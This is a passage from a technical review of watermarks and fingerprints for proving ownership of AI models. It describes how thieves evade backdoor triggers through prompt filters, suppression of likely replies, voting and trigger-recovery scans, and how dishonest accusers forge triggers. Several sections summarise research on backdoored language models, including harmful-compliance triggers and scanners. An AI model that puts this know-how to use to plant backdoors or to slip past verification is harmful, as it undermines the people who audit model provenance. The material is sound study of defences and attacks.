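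They tried this on three fingerprints whose prompts come from an automatic search. The search keeps changing tokens until the model gives the desired reply, producing a jumble of scripts and word fragments. Two of the three schemes find prompts for a finished model without training it further, so they are not strictly backdoor watermarks. With a filter of about a billion parameters, the thief blocked essentially all the fingerprint prompts and lost almost nothing on ordinary ones. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, caught about 90% in one case when used as the filter. Nasery and colleagues don't list unnatural wording among the weaknesses of Implicit Fingerprint, so this filter should be much less useful against it.

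### Over-confident replies

The thief can also interfere with the reply instead of the prompt. Training a model to recite a few secret replies makes it assign them far higher probabilities than it assigns to most of its other answers. For example, if the owner's reply is "teapot", the model might give that word a probability of 0.99. The simplest attack skips the most likely token, here "teapot", and takes a less likely one.

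This often fails because the next candidates may be "Teapot" or "tea", or the model may write "The answer is teapot". The attack defeated about 80% of the triggers in Xu and colleagues' fingerprint when the owner checked only the start of the reply, but 38% when the owner accepted the secret keyword anywhere in it.

Nasery and colleagues therefore tried two stronger versions. One blocks the most likely first tokens, and words that begin the same way, for several steps. The other drafts several replies, looks for a word that keeps appearing with high probability, and makes that word less likely. Blocking likely words also spoils correct answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, so the thief intervenes only when the model's confidence passes a threshold.

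The table gives their results for fingerprints that owners train or edit into a model, when the owner's checks are relatively lenient. The loss in performance is relative to the unattacked model, averaged over tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and trivia.

| Secret prompt and reply | Triggers defeated | Performance lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decryption request, fixed sentence (Xu and colleagues) | 100% | under 5% |
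| Uncommon question, random word | 95% | under 6% |
| Ordinary question, unlikely but sensible word | 100% | under 5% |
| Ordinary question, fitting reply (Implicit Fingerprint) | 100% | about 5% |
| Short phrase, short reply, added by editing the model | about 90% | under 10% |
| Question about an invented novel, asked in four ways | about 70% to 95% | very little |
| Any health question, statistical pattern in the reply | 65% | 8% |

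According to the paper's abstract, these attacks can bypass ownership checks "completely" for ten schemes, but its summary lists success rates of 100% for eight schemes and 94% and 65% for the other two. The tested models had roughly one or eight billion parameters, and the tests did not cover models that use tools or reason at length.

An owner could reduce the model's confidence by training less on the secret replies. But Nasery and colleagues point out that fingerprints trained this way fade more easily when someone fine-tunes the model. The edited fingerprint in the fifth row was harder to suppress partly because editing made the model less certain of the reply.

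The health watermark instead uses a secret rule that, for each token, divides the words that might follow it into "green" and "red" ones. The owner trains the model to favor green words when the subject is health, then counts them in the suspect model's replies. Any health question can serve as a trigger, so nothing in the prompt reveals the test.

But the preference for green words leaked into other subjects. When Nasery and colleagues gave the model a single common word to start from, about 35% of the resulting texts showed the watermark at the 1% significance level. They compared the model's word probabilities with those of another model, inferred which words were green, and made them less likely. The owner could still pool evidence from many replies to look for the watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which develops this type of watermark, reports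 a 100% success rate after fine-tuning and after another model had paraphrased the replies. Neither fine-tuning nor paraphrasing exploits the leak, so these results don't show whether the newer version would resist Nasery and colleagues' attack.

The same tests show how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the data. Training on French conversations reduced the success rate of Xu and colleagues' fingerprint to between 0% and 40%, but Fu and colleagues removed none of the fingerprint when they fine-tuned models on a different collection of instructions.

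### Letting several models vote

Hitaj and Mancini's voting attack on digit readers also works on language models. Fu and colleagues combined a fingerprinted model with two others, assuming that each might carry a different owner's fingerprint. At each step, every model lists its 20 most likely next tokens. The thief keeps tokens that appear on at least two lists, averages their probabilities and picks the token with the highest average. If two lists have nothing in common, the method keeps both. The owner's secret words normally appear on only one list, so the method discards them.

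This method suppressed every trigger for all three fingerprints tested, across six models. It also matched or beat the best single model in the group on ordinary tasks, but it requires running three models.

In a second version, each model writes a complete reply and votes for whichever of the others' replies it scores as most predictable. This suppressed 98% of Xu and colleagues' fingerprints, but only 78% of Implicit Fingerprint's, whose replies read more naturally. The attack is cheap because the two helper models were freely available and similar in size to the fingerprinted ones. But the thief still needs other good models, which raises the earlier question of why someone who has them would steal one.

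### Distinct activations

*LLM Forensics* comes closest to repeating the firing-frequency experiment on a large model. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper checked whether each feature was on or off at the last word of the trigger. It compared this with ordinary training text and with plain requests to translate into French or German, because the trigger makes the model switch languages.

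When triggers made up 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, the best single feature in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model identified them with an F1 score of about 0.95. The score rose to 1.0 when triggers made up about 1% of the data. In layer 26, the best scores at 0.02% were below 0.3, so the thief would have to examine the right layer.

The researchers knew the triggers and used them to choose the best feature. A thief without any triggers would have no obvious way to know which of the tens of thousands of features to watch. An autoencoder trained on data without triggers still had features that scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers again needed the triggers to find them. A thief could instead flag any query that activates a rarely used feature, as the firing-frequency detector does with neurons. The experiment doesn't show how many ordinary queries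 that would flag.

A trigger may also make a prompt's representation inside the model look more ordinary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved a harmful request's representation away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones, much as a stamped 1 ends up among the 7s. A detector that compares the prompt only with harmless ones might therefore miss it. A thief could still notice that the request's representation doesn't match its wording.

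### Recovering the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse searched for a trigger among small changes to an image. That search is much harder with text, because a language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of malicious backdoors, narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data.

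They give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. A program collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each one in front of some ordinary prompts. It gives the string a score

L = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · usual reply)

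where the Greek letters are weights and lower scores are more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the reply is, since a trigger with a fixed reply leaves the model little choice. The last term measures how likely the model's usual reply remains. The program then runs the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

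Forty-one of the models had learned to repeat one hostile sentence whenever a certain word appeared between vertical bars. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Part of a trigger was sometimes enough; in the smallest model, a single token from it produced the hostile sentence about half the time.

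A thief could run the same scan on a fingerprinted model, then search incoming prompts for the recovered string. However, Microsoft's research summary *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss triggers added for fingerprinting, so the 36 successes don't show how often it would detect watermarks.

Triggers defined by a topic are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's score ranked that text second, between two pieces of numerical noise. At best, an inspector would learn roughly which topic to investigate.

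### A mark inside correct answers

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids unusual replies by putting the watermark in the model's hidden representations of facts it has already learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. When asked which country Paris is the capital of, the model still answers "France".

The owner picks one fact for each bit of a secret string, usually 64 in total, and prefers facts on which the model is at least 90% confident. Each fact gets two random directions at right angles to each other, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then looks for a shift δ that turns the representation of "Paris" in a chosen layer towards the direction for the desired bit. The shift minimises

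−ln P(correct answer) + λ₁ · KL(y‖p) + λ₂ · ‖p − y‖²

The first term keeps the answer correct. In the other two, y indicates the intended direction, and p describes how closely the shifted representation matches each available direction. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The λ's are weights. A direct calculation then changes the model's parameters so that "Paris" produces the shifted representation by itself.

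An owner who has a copy of the parameters can read each bit by checking which of the two directions is closer. An owner who can only query the model needs its raw scores (logits) for a chosen set of next tokens. Before release, this owner must also record how each secret direction affects those scores and how the marked model responds to a separate set of secret prompts. The owner later sends the same prompts to the suspect model, measures how far its scores have drifted, and corrects for the drift before reading the bits.

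Dai and colleagues argue that most commercial services provide such scores, but here the thief runs the service and can return text without them. This would defeat the check even if the thief recognised none of the prompts, just as a service that returns only labels defeats the proof that Bogdanov and colleagues propose.

In a test on five fine-tuned models with the scores available, the owner misread between 4.7% and 15.6% of the bits without the correction and at most 1.6% with it. For 64 bits, 1.6% is one error, which occurred in three of the five models. Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches, so the owner could not have claimed these three. Allowing one error would fix this, and a random string would still pass only about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ tries. Dai and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes.

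The mark may harm performance more than the paper's word "negligible" suggests. Scores on 15 benchmarks changed by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512 bits. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as they appear to, these are changes of 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points.

SEAL's prompts should be hard to recognise from their wording, because customers ask about capitals too. But while entangled training pulls the representations of triggers towards those of ordinary inputs, SEAL turns each marked subject's representation towards its own random direction, which might make it stand out in that layer. Dai and colleagues tested whether a thief could remove the mark, even if the thief knew which layers contained it, but their main experiments don't test whether a thief could spot the prompts.

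### Secret phrases in image generators

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, audited two watermarks for models that generate images from written descriptions, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark. WatermarkDM makes the model respond to a prompt containing the trigger with a picture close to one fixed reference image. SleeperMark hides a string of bits in pictures that otherwise vary as usual, and the owner reads the bits with a decoding program.

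The audit's prompt test looks for a word that doesn't belong. It uses a medium-sized version of GPT-2 to measure how surprising each word is after the words before it (m) and how surprising it is by itself (q). The prompt's score is

S = σ(largest value of m/q), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The image test generates several pictures from the prompt with the trigger and several from the same prompt without it. It measures how much the pictures vary within each group, then calculates the relative change in that variation between the groups.

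| Watermark | Prompt test | Image test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WatermarkDM | 96.42% | 93.30% |
| SleeperMark | 95.81% | 2.45% |

The prompt test exposed both watermarks, but the image test exposed only WatermarkDM, because its trigger keeps producing the same picture and so leaves almost no variety among the images.

The prompt scores are less decisive than they look. They aren't detection rates, and they can't fall below 50%, because m/q is never negative. A word that is equally surprising with and without its context scores 73%, and a score near 96% means the word is a little over three times as surprising in context as by itself. The audit lists no scores for ordinary prompts, so a thief couldn't tell from it how many customers a filter would flag. Unusual names and invented words could easily score highly.

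False alarms might not harm the thief much, though. The thief could delete the suspicious word and generate a picture from the rest of the prompt, instead of returning a random one. Most customers would get roughly what they asked for, and the owner's trigger would be gone.

Qi and colleagues propose a watermark without a secret phrase, so a prompt filter has nothing to detect. But a trusted authority needs a copy of the suspect model, for example its parameters, to verify the watermark, so an owner who can only send prompts to that model can't use this method.

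### Robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. A secret input that changes those movements could be dangerous. Ordinary behaviour is also weak evidence of copying, because two unrelated models may move a robot in almost the same way. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardVLA, a watermark that doesn't affect the movements.

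One method hides a short secret message in the camera images used for training. To check a suspect model, an auditor first confirms that it can still do its tasks, then temporarily replaces two of its parts. The auditor swaps the projector, which passes visual information to the language model, for a special one, and swaps the part that produces movements for a classifier, which estimates the probability that the model carries the watermark. The auditor trains both replacements to tell the marked model from an unmarked one and from one trained with other hidden messages.

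Sun and colleagues report that the watermark remains detectable after others adapt the model to new tasks. But they assume that whoever runs the suspect model gives the auditor access to the necessary parts. A thief who controls that access can refuse it or connect the auditor to a different model. The thief doesn't need a detector to recognize the test, because the auditor has to ask to swap parts.

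### Which classifier results carry over?

The results that depend on inputs and outputs carry over best to language models. As with image models, strange inputs are easy to filter and voting suppresses the owner's replies. The evidence about hidden layers is weaker. *LLM Forensics* and Bullwinkel et al. show that triggers can leave clear traces inside large models, but the backdoors they studied were not ownership marks. An anomaly detector trained only on ordinary prompts could miss a fingerprint written as an ordinary question.

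None of these studies of large models tested entangled training with the soft nearest neighbour loss, so it is unknown whether mixing the representations of secret and ordinary prompts would hide a fingerprint or help it survive extraction. SEAL's distillation test doesn't answer the question about extraction. Distillation usually means training a new model on an existing model's answers, but SEAL's test trained the marked model on another model's answers. Unlike an extracted copy, that model began with the mark already in its parameters.

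## What does detection do to the proof of ownership?

A filter that recognises triggers increases the number of queries the owner needs to prove ownership, and a very good filter makes the proof practically impossible. Suppose a stolen copy gives the owner's answer on 58% of the triggers. With no filter, seven queries are usually enough to show this. If a filter catches 90% of the triggers, the owner needs about 270 queries, and if it catches 99.93%, about 4.9 million. A court could bypass the filter by ordering the thief to hand over the parameters, but the owner needs some evidence to obtain that order. Courts also have to guard against false accusations, because a dishonest accuser can prepare triggers that incriminate innocent models.

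### The owner's test

According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, the main question in a model theft case is likely to be whether the suspect model was stolen or trained legitimately for a similar purpose. The owner's test starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect is legitimate. If so, it should give the owner's answers about as often as unrelated models do. The owner rejects the hypothesis if the suspect gives those answers so often that an unrelated model would rarely do the same. The significance level, often 5% or 1%, is the risk the owner accepts of wrongly identifying a legitimate model as stolen. The test's power is the probability that it identifies a real copy.

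When the trigger labels are random, the owner can calculate the unrelated rate. Poursiami and colleagues draw each of their 50 labels from a secret key, without regard to the picture or to any model's answers. With ten classes, an unrelated model matches each label with a probability of one in ten, even if it is strongly biased. A model that reads every strange picture as a 7 still matches only where the key happened to produce a 7. The probability of getting at least M matches by luck is

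p = Σ (from j = M to 50) C(50, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ʲ

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of 50. To check the calculation, they ran 36,000 trials per data set on models that had no watermark or had one from a different key. On MNIST, 0.925% of the trials reached the eleven matches needed at the 1% level, and the formula predicts 0.935%.

This calculation doesn't work for the stamped 1s, because they all have the label 7. If an unrelated model misreads one stamped 1 as a 7, it will probably misread others too, so 50 matches aren't 50 separate pieces of evidence. It is safer to compare whole models. A judge could train 19 unrelated models in a similar way and check whether the suspect matches more often than all of them. An innocent suspect would do so only one time in 20.

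Jia and colleagues use a t-test, which compares average rates, and assume that unrelated models match 10% of the time on a ten-class task. They calculate that the owner needs only 30 queries if the copy's success rate is above 23%, where 30 is the smallest sample for which they trust the test's approximation. At a success rate of 18.74%, they estimate just under 100 queries. This estimate is probably too high, because their results table gives 18.74% as the rate after subtracting the rate for unmarked models, but their calculation treats it as the rate before subtraction.

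They describe 10% as a cautious assumption because the unmarked models they observed often had much lower match rates. But in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, unmarked models gave the owner's answer on 17.53% of the entangled triggers. An owner who assumed 10% and tested such a model with 100 queries at the 5% significance level would wrongly accuse it about 70% of the time.

Testing many suspects also produces false accusations. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 services, of which ten run stolen copies, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power. The test will flag about eight of the stolen copies and about 50 innocent services. A positive result at the 5% level may justify a closer look at a service, but after so many tests it is far too weak to establish that the service runs a stolen copy.

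Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) address this problem on a larger scale in *DAWN*. Their system returns false answers to fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries. If a customer trains a copy on the answers, the copy also learns the false ones, which then serve as triggers for identifying it. A service with a million customers has a million sets of triggers to try on a suspect model, and this multiplies the risk of a false match by up to a million. *DAWN* calculates how many triggers each customer needs to keep the total risk below 2⁻⁶⁴ while allowing a copy to get half its triggers wrong. The number is 109 on a ten-class task, 47 with 43 classes and 27 with 256.

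### How many queries a filter adds

If a filter catches a share d of the triggers and answers them at random, a copy that would have given the owner's answer 58% of the time gives it at the rate

p₁ = (1 − d) × 0.58 + d × 0.10

The 58% is roughly what Jia and colleagues found for extracted copies on Fashion-MNIST. With p₀ as the unrelated rate, here 0.10, the number of queries needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

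The number 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to a power of 80%.

| Share of triggers caught | Rate the owner sees | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 7 |
| 90% | 14.8% | about 270 |
| 92.82% (Isolation Forest) | 13.4% | about 510 |
| 99% | 10.48% | about 24,500 |
| 99.93% (Local Outlier Factor) | 10.03% | about 4.9 million |

The first row uses an exact calculation because the approximation is poor for so few queries. An innocent model would match three or more of seven triggers 2.6% of the time, while the copy would do so 88% of the time. The two named detectors are the ones Jia and colleagues tried on entangled triggers.

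The owner needs far fewer queries if slightly more triggers get past the filter, because the number of queries is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. If a filter catches 99% of triggers instead of 90%, the gap is one tenth as wide and the owner needs about 90 times as many queries.

The test in the last row is infeasible for reasons besides cost. The owner would need millions of different triggers, because sending the same image again usually brings the same answer and so adds no evidence, but MNIST has only 70,000 images. The two rates also differ by only 0.03 percentage points, so the owner would have to know the rate for unrelated models more precisely than that. Even a slight error in the assumed 10% could make an unrelated model look like a copy or hide a real copy.

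The calculation also assumes that the filter misses triggers at random. If the filter mostly misses triggers that the copy classifies as it would ordinary images, the missed triggers will produce fewer matches and the owner will need even more queries.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, use a simpler formula with stricter limits on error:

N = 2(Z_{α/2} + Z_β)² / d²

Here d is the success rate minus that of unmarked models, not the share of triggers caught. α is the risk of a false accusation, β is the risk of missing a copy, and each Z is the matching cut-off on a bell curve. With α at 0.01%, β at 1% and d at 10%, the formula gives 7,730 queries. This is much more than an owner needs, because the formula treats d as a number of standard deviations, while a match-or-no-match result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With the same α and β, the earlier formula gives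 only about 440 queries to tell a rate of 20% from one of 10%.

Xu and colleagues list 150,978 queries to prove ownership with an entangled watermark on bird photographs, where the thief's best extraction attack had cut the watermark's success rate to 1.6%. That count leaves out the factor of 2 in their formula, which gives about 302,000. Extraction can therefore make the proof require a very large number of queries even when the thief has no filter.

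### Why random answers can give the thief away

The table assumes that unrelated models match 10% of the time, but for good triggers the rate is much lower. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found that unrelated CIFAR-10 models gave the owner's answer on at most 1.8% of entangled triggers. A thief who detected every trigger and answered it at random would still match 10% of the time, which is more often than an unrelated model would. If the owner sent 42 queries and treated three or more matches as evidence of copying, the test would flag an innocent model about 4% of the time and the filtered copy about 80% of the time.

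The other answers are suspicious too. A digit classifier that wasn't stolen should classify nearly every stamped 1 as a 1, but random answers are wrong nine times out of ten. The owner can also send the same image twice. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer both times, while a service that draws a new random class usually doesn't. These results show that the service treats stamped images differently, but they don't prove theft, because an honest company might also filter strange inputs to protect itself from attacks.

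The thief avoids this by answering as an unrelated model would. Given an image of a 1 stamped with the trigger, the thief's service should answer "1", which even a small classifier trained on true labels can do. If the filter catches every trigger, the service's answers match those of an innocent service, and nobody can tell the two apart, however many queries they send.

An imperfect filter still leaves some evidence, which is easier to find when unrelated models have a low match rate. If that rate is 1.8% and the thief imitates those models, the owner needs fewer than 100 queries instead of 270 when the filter catches 90% of triggers. With a filter that catches 99.93%, the owner needs about 710,000 queries, which is still far too many for most owners.

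### How the owner can respond

An owner can send the triggers through ordinary customer accounts. Liu and colleagues point out that the operator of a suspect model need not know about the test. Using these accounts evades a thief who watches for the owner's account or for a sudden batch of strange images, but a filter that checks each image separately can still detect the triggers.

DAWN has an additional weakness because its triggers are images that the thief once sent to the owner's service. The thief can keep those images and check each new query against them. To prevent exact matches, Szyller and colleagues add a little noise to each trigger. The thief then has to measure the query's distance to every stored image, which took over seven seconds per query with 100,000 photographs. A search index that finds similar images without comparing them all would probably cut that time a lot.

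Fresh triggers help against a thief who has seen the old ones. Triggers with random labels work well for this because the owner can train several hundred into the model and use only 50 in each dispute. Entangled triggers are harder to replace. The owner can stamp new 1s, but they all have the same white square, so a thief who learns about the square can block them all. New triggers also don't help against an anomaly detector, which doesn't need to have seen any triggers before.

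To register the triggers, Poursiami and colleagues suggest that the owner publish either a sealed record of the secret key or a separate sealed record for each trigger. Opening the record of the key reveals every trigger at once, while separate records let the owner reveal a few and keep the rest secret.

Giving the judge access to the model's parameters is the most effective response to a filter. The judge can then run the model without the filter, so the number of queries falls from 270 or 4.9 million back to seven. Access doesn't help if the thief has already removed the watermark or if extraction never copied it. Lee and colleagues also assume that a thief will grant access only during litigation, so a filter may protect the thief by hiding the evidence that the owner needs to start a case.

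The judge must also check that the thief hands over the right model. When a suspect contests a verdict in DAWN, the judge compares the submitted model with the service on the triggers. In a court-ordered handover, a thief could defeat this check by submitting the small unrelated classifier that answers the flagged queries, because it would agree with the service on every trigger the filter catches. The judge should also compare the two on many ordinary images, because the stolen model answers those and an unrelated classifier would disagree with it on some of them.

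### Framing an innocent model

Liu and colleagues studied a dishonest accuser who wants to claim ownership of models that other people trained independently. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. The accuser trains a model, makes adversarial examples that fool it and several other models, and registers those examples as triggers. A model that someone else later releases for the same task makes many of the same mistakes, which look like evidence of copying.

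In the experiments, each trigger set had 100 images. The accuser could change each pixel by at most 16, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the pictures were still easy to recognise. The accuser made the triggers before the suspect model existed and never had access to it. To make the mistakes carry over to that model, the accuser used ten additional models for CIFAR-10.

A judge needs a threshold for the share of triggers a suspect model must match to be called stolen. Liu and colleagues considered three. The most lenient is the highest score among unrelated models, and the strictest is the lowest score among known copies of a marked model. The third, which they consider the most sensible, is an average over both kinds of model. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the innocent model had a different architecture and different training images from the accuser's.

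| Watermark that the accuser imitated | Average threshold | Strictest threshold | Triggers the innocent model matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract pictures | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Triggers made by an encoder | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |

All four false claims passed the average threshold. Liu and colleagues state that only the encoder watermark resisted false claims at the strictest threshold, but by their own figures DAWN did too in this setting. False claims worked better when the two models had the same architecture, with the innocent model matching 100% of the forged entangled triggers.

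The attack takes little computing time. Making the triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes to train each additional model. The accuser's own model can also be fairly inaccurate. One with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the average threshold for every scheme against an innocent model with 86.3% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also targeted Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image analysis service, using a model they had trained on photographs of celebrities. Amazon's model matched about 68% of the forged triggers, enough to pass the strictest threshold for every scheme. This was an easy test for the entangled watermark, though, because that watermark hadn't worked on this task. Real copies matched only 2.0% of its genuine triggers, less than the 3.7% for unrelated models.

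The attack requires data similar to the suspect model's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

False claims also threaten fingerprints that an owner finds in a finished model without training it further. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers a fingerprint that carries over to other models and then claims ownership of any model registered later. The existing fingerprinting methods it tested were vulnerable to this attack.

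### Pirate watermarks and forged triggers

A thief can also falsely claim to own a stolen model. The thief can retrain it on new triggers, which adds a pirate watermark beside the owner's. Or the thief can leave the model unchanged, alter images until it gives the desired answers, and present those images as triggers. Lee and colleagues did this with changes almost too small to see. Either way, both sides can show the judge a set of triggers that works.

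If the thief has only added a watermark, the judge can run both sets of triggers on both models. The owner's triggers should work on the original and the copy, but the thief's should work only on the copy, because the thief added them after stealing the model. Forged images are harder to sort out this way, because if the thief copied the parameters directly, images that fool the copy will fool the original too.

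Lee and colleagues propose that the judge ask each side for an equally accurate version of the model without the watermark. The owner can supply one from before the watermark was added, but the thief can't. With entangled training, however, the owner usually trains the watermark and the ordinary task together, and so may never have had an unmarked version. The owner could train one for the dispute, but that may cost nearly as much as training the original.

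A thief who can remove the owner's watermark could also meet the judge's demand. Lee and colleagues tested an attack in which the thief extracts the model to weaken the owner's watermark, then adds their own. On German traffic signs, the final model gave the thief's answer on 100% of the thief's triggers and the owner's answer on 32.03% of the entangled triggers. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 99.93% and 12.08%, though the owner's watermark had worked on only 15.54% of its triggers before the attack. On MNIST, both watermarks worked on 100% of their triggers, so the attack gave the thief no advantage.

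Adding a pirate watermark doesn't always weaken the owner's. In the lightweight classifiers that Poursiami and colleagues studied, adding one either left the owner's watermark detectable or lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percentage points.

### Commitments and dates

An owner can prevent most forgery by registering the model and its triggers before release. To do this, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model and triggers, somewhere that records the date. The code doesn't reveal the data used to calculate it, and nobody can later find different data that produce the same code. The owner reveals the data only in a dispute. Including the owner's name in the data ties the triggers to the owner, even if the trigger images have no connection to anyone.

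Forged triggers and pirate watermarks then fail because the thief can make them only after getting the model, and the owner's commitment is dated earlier. But dates don't stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues describe, in which the accuser makes and registers the triggers before the innocent model exists. Dates can even favour the accuser. Under DAWN's rules, a suspect can dispute a claim only by showing that it registered its own model, and the model with the earlier date counts as the original, so a company that trained its model honestly but registered it later would lose.

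In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a dated commitment. Without one, an accuser can wait until the suspect's model is on the market and then make triggers that fool only that model. The judge could test those triggers on many unrelated models and find nothing wrong.

### How a judge can vet triggers

A judge can check a set of triggers by training several unrelated models and running the triggers on them. If the test also flags those models as stolen, the triggers are worthless as evidence. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can make repeated claims may learn how the judge's models behave and design triggers that don't flag them. They suggest limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive.

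The judge could also choose the triggers before the owner trains the model. This would stop the accuser from picking adversarial examples, but the owner would have to involve the judge for every model, including the many that never lead to a dispute. For entangled watermarks, the judge would also need access to the owner's model, because the best place for the white square depends on it.

The judge might only need to draw the labels at random after the owner has committed to the images. By the same reasoning that Poursiami and colleagues use, an unrelated model would match each label with a probability of one in ten, whatever the images look like. The accuser must not be able to redraw the labels, because trying about a hundred secret keys should produce one that passes the 1% test against any given model. This approach wouldn't suit standard entangled watermarks either. All their triggers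 share one target class, so the judge would draw only one label, and a biased model could match every trigger with a probability of one in ten.

Hidden triggers are harder to vet by eye. A judge who sees an ordinary photograph of a car labeled "airplane" can't tell whether the owner trained that answer into the model or found an image that fools every model. Adversarial examples can also pass for the nearly invisible triggers that Li and Zhang's encoder makes. Even a visible trigger can mislead, because the stamped images may contain other small changes. Jia and colleagues' optional step adds such changes, some of which make an unmarked model less likely to give the owner's answer. A dishonest accuser makes similar changes to make that answer more likely. The judge has to run the images through unrelated models to distinguish a real watermark from a fake one, and that check works equally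 well for hidden and visible triggers.

The makers of a suspect model can partly protect themselves by training it to resist adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the innocent model's matches fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, but its accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%. A match rate of 32.5% would still pass the average threshold of 29.0% for abstract pictures.

A stricter threshold protects innocent developers, but it makes a filter more effective. Suppose a direct copy has learned every entangled trigger, and a filter gives random answers to the ones it catches. With the strictest CIFAR-10 threshold, 64.0%, the thief escapes if the filter catches just over 40% of the triggers. With the average threshold, 32.9%, the filter has to catch about 75%. With the lowest, 1.8%, the random answers would expose the copy even if the filter caught every trigger. Sending more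 queries doesn't help when the threshold is fixed, because the average result stays the same. Triggers that unrelated models almost never match are therefore valuable, because they let the judge set a low threshold without accusing many innocent developers.

An authority that has the parameters of both models may not need triggers. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers an authority that also knows how the later model was trained. The paper's threat model includes an accuser who steals a close relative of someone's model and presents it as the parent. To stop the accuser from inventing evidence, the platform that hosts the models keeps records such as their starting parameters.

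### No known court case

There appears to be no reported court case in which an owner used a backdoor watermark to prove that someone had copied a model. Private settlements could have involved such evidence without anyone reporting it. Recent lawsuits over copying in AI mostly concern training data. In one group of cases, two publishers and a group of authors allege that the companies behind the Grok model used pirated books (Law360, *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*). *FALC* mentions court rulings on whether a model had stored copyrighted material, which is a different question from whether one model is a copy of another.

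No court has yet had to decide how many matches are enough to prove ownership, or how to interpret a service that gives strange answers only to the owner's triggers. Researchers have therefore chosen their own significance levels, which range from 5% down to 2⁻⁶⁴.
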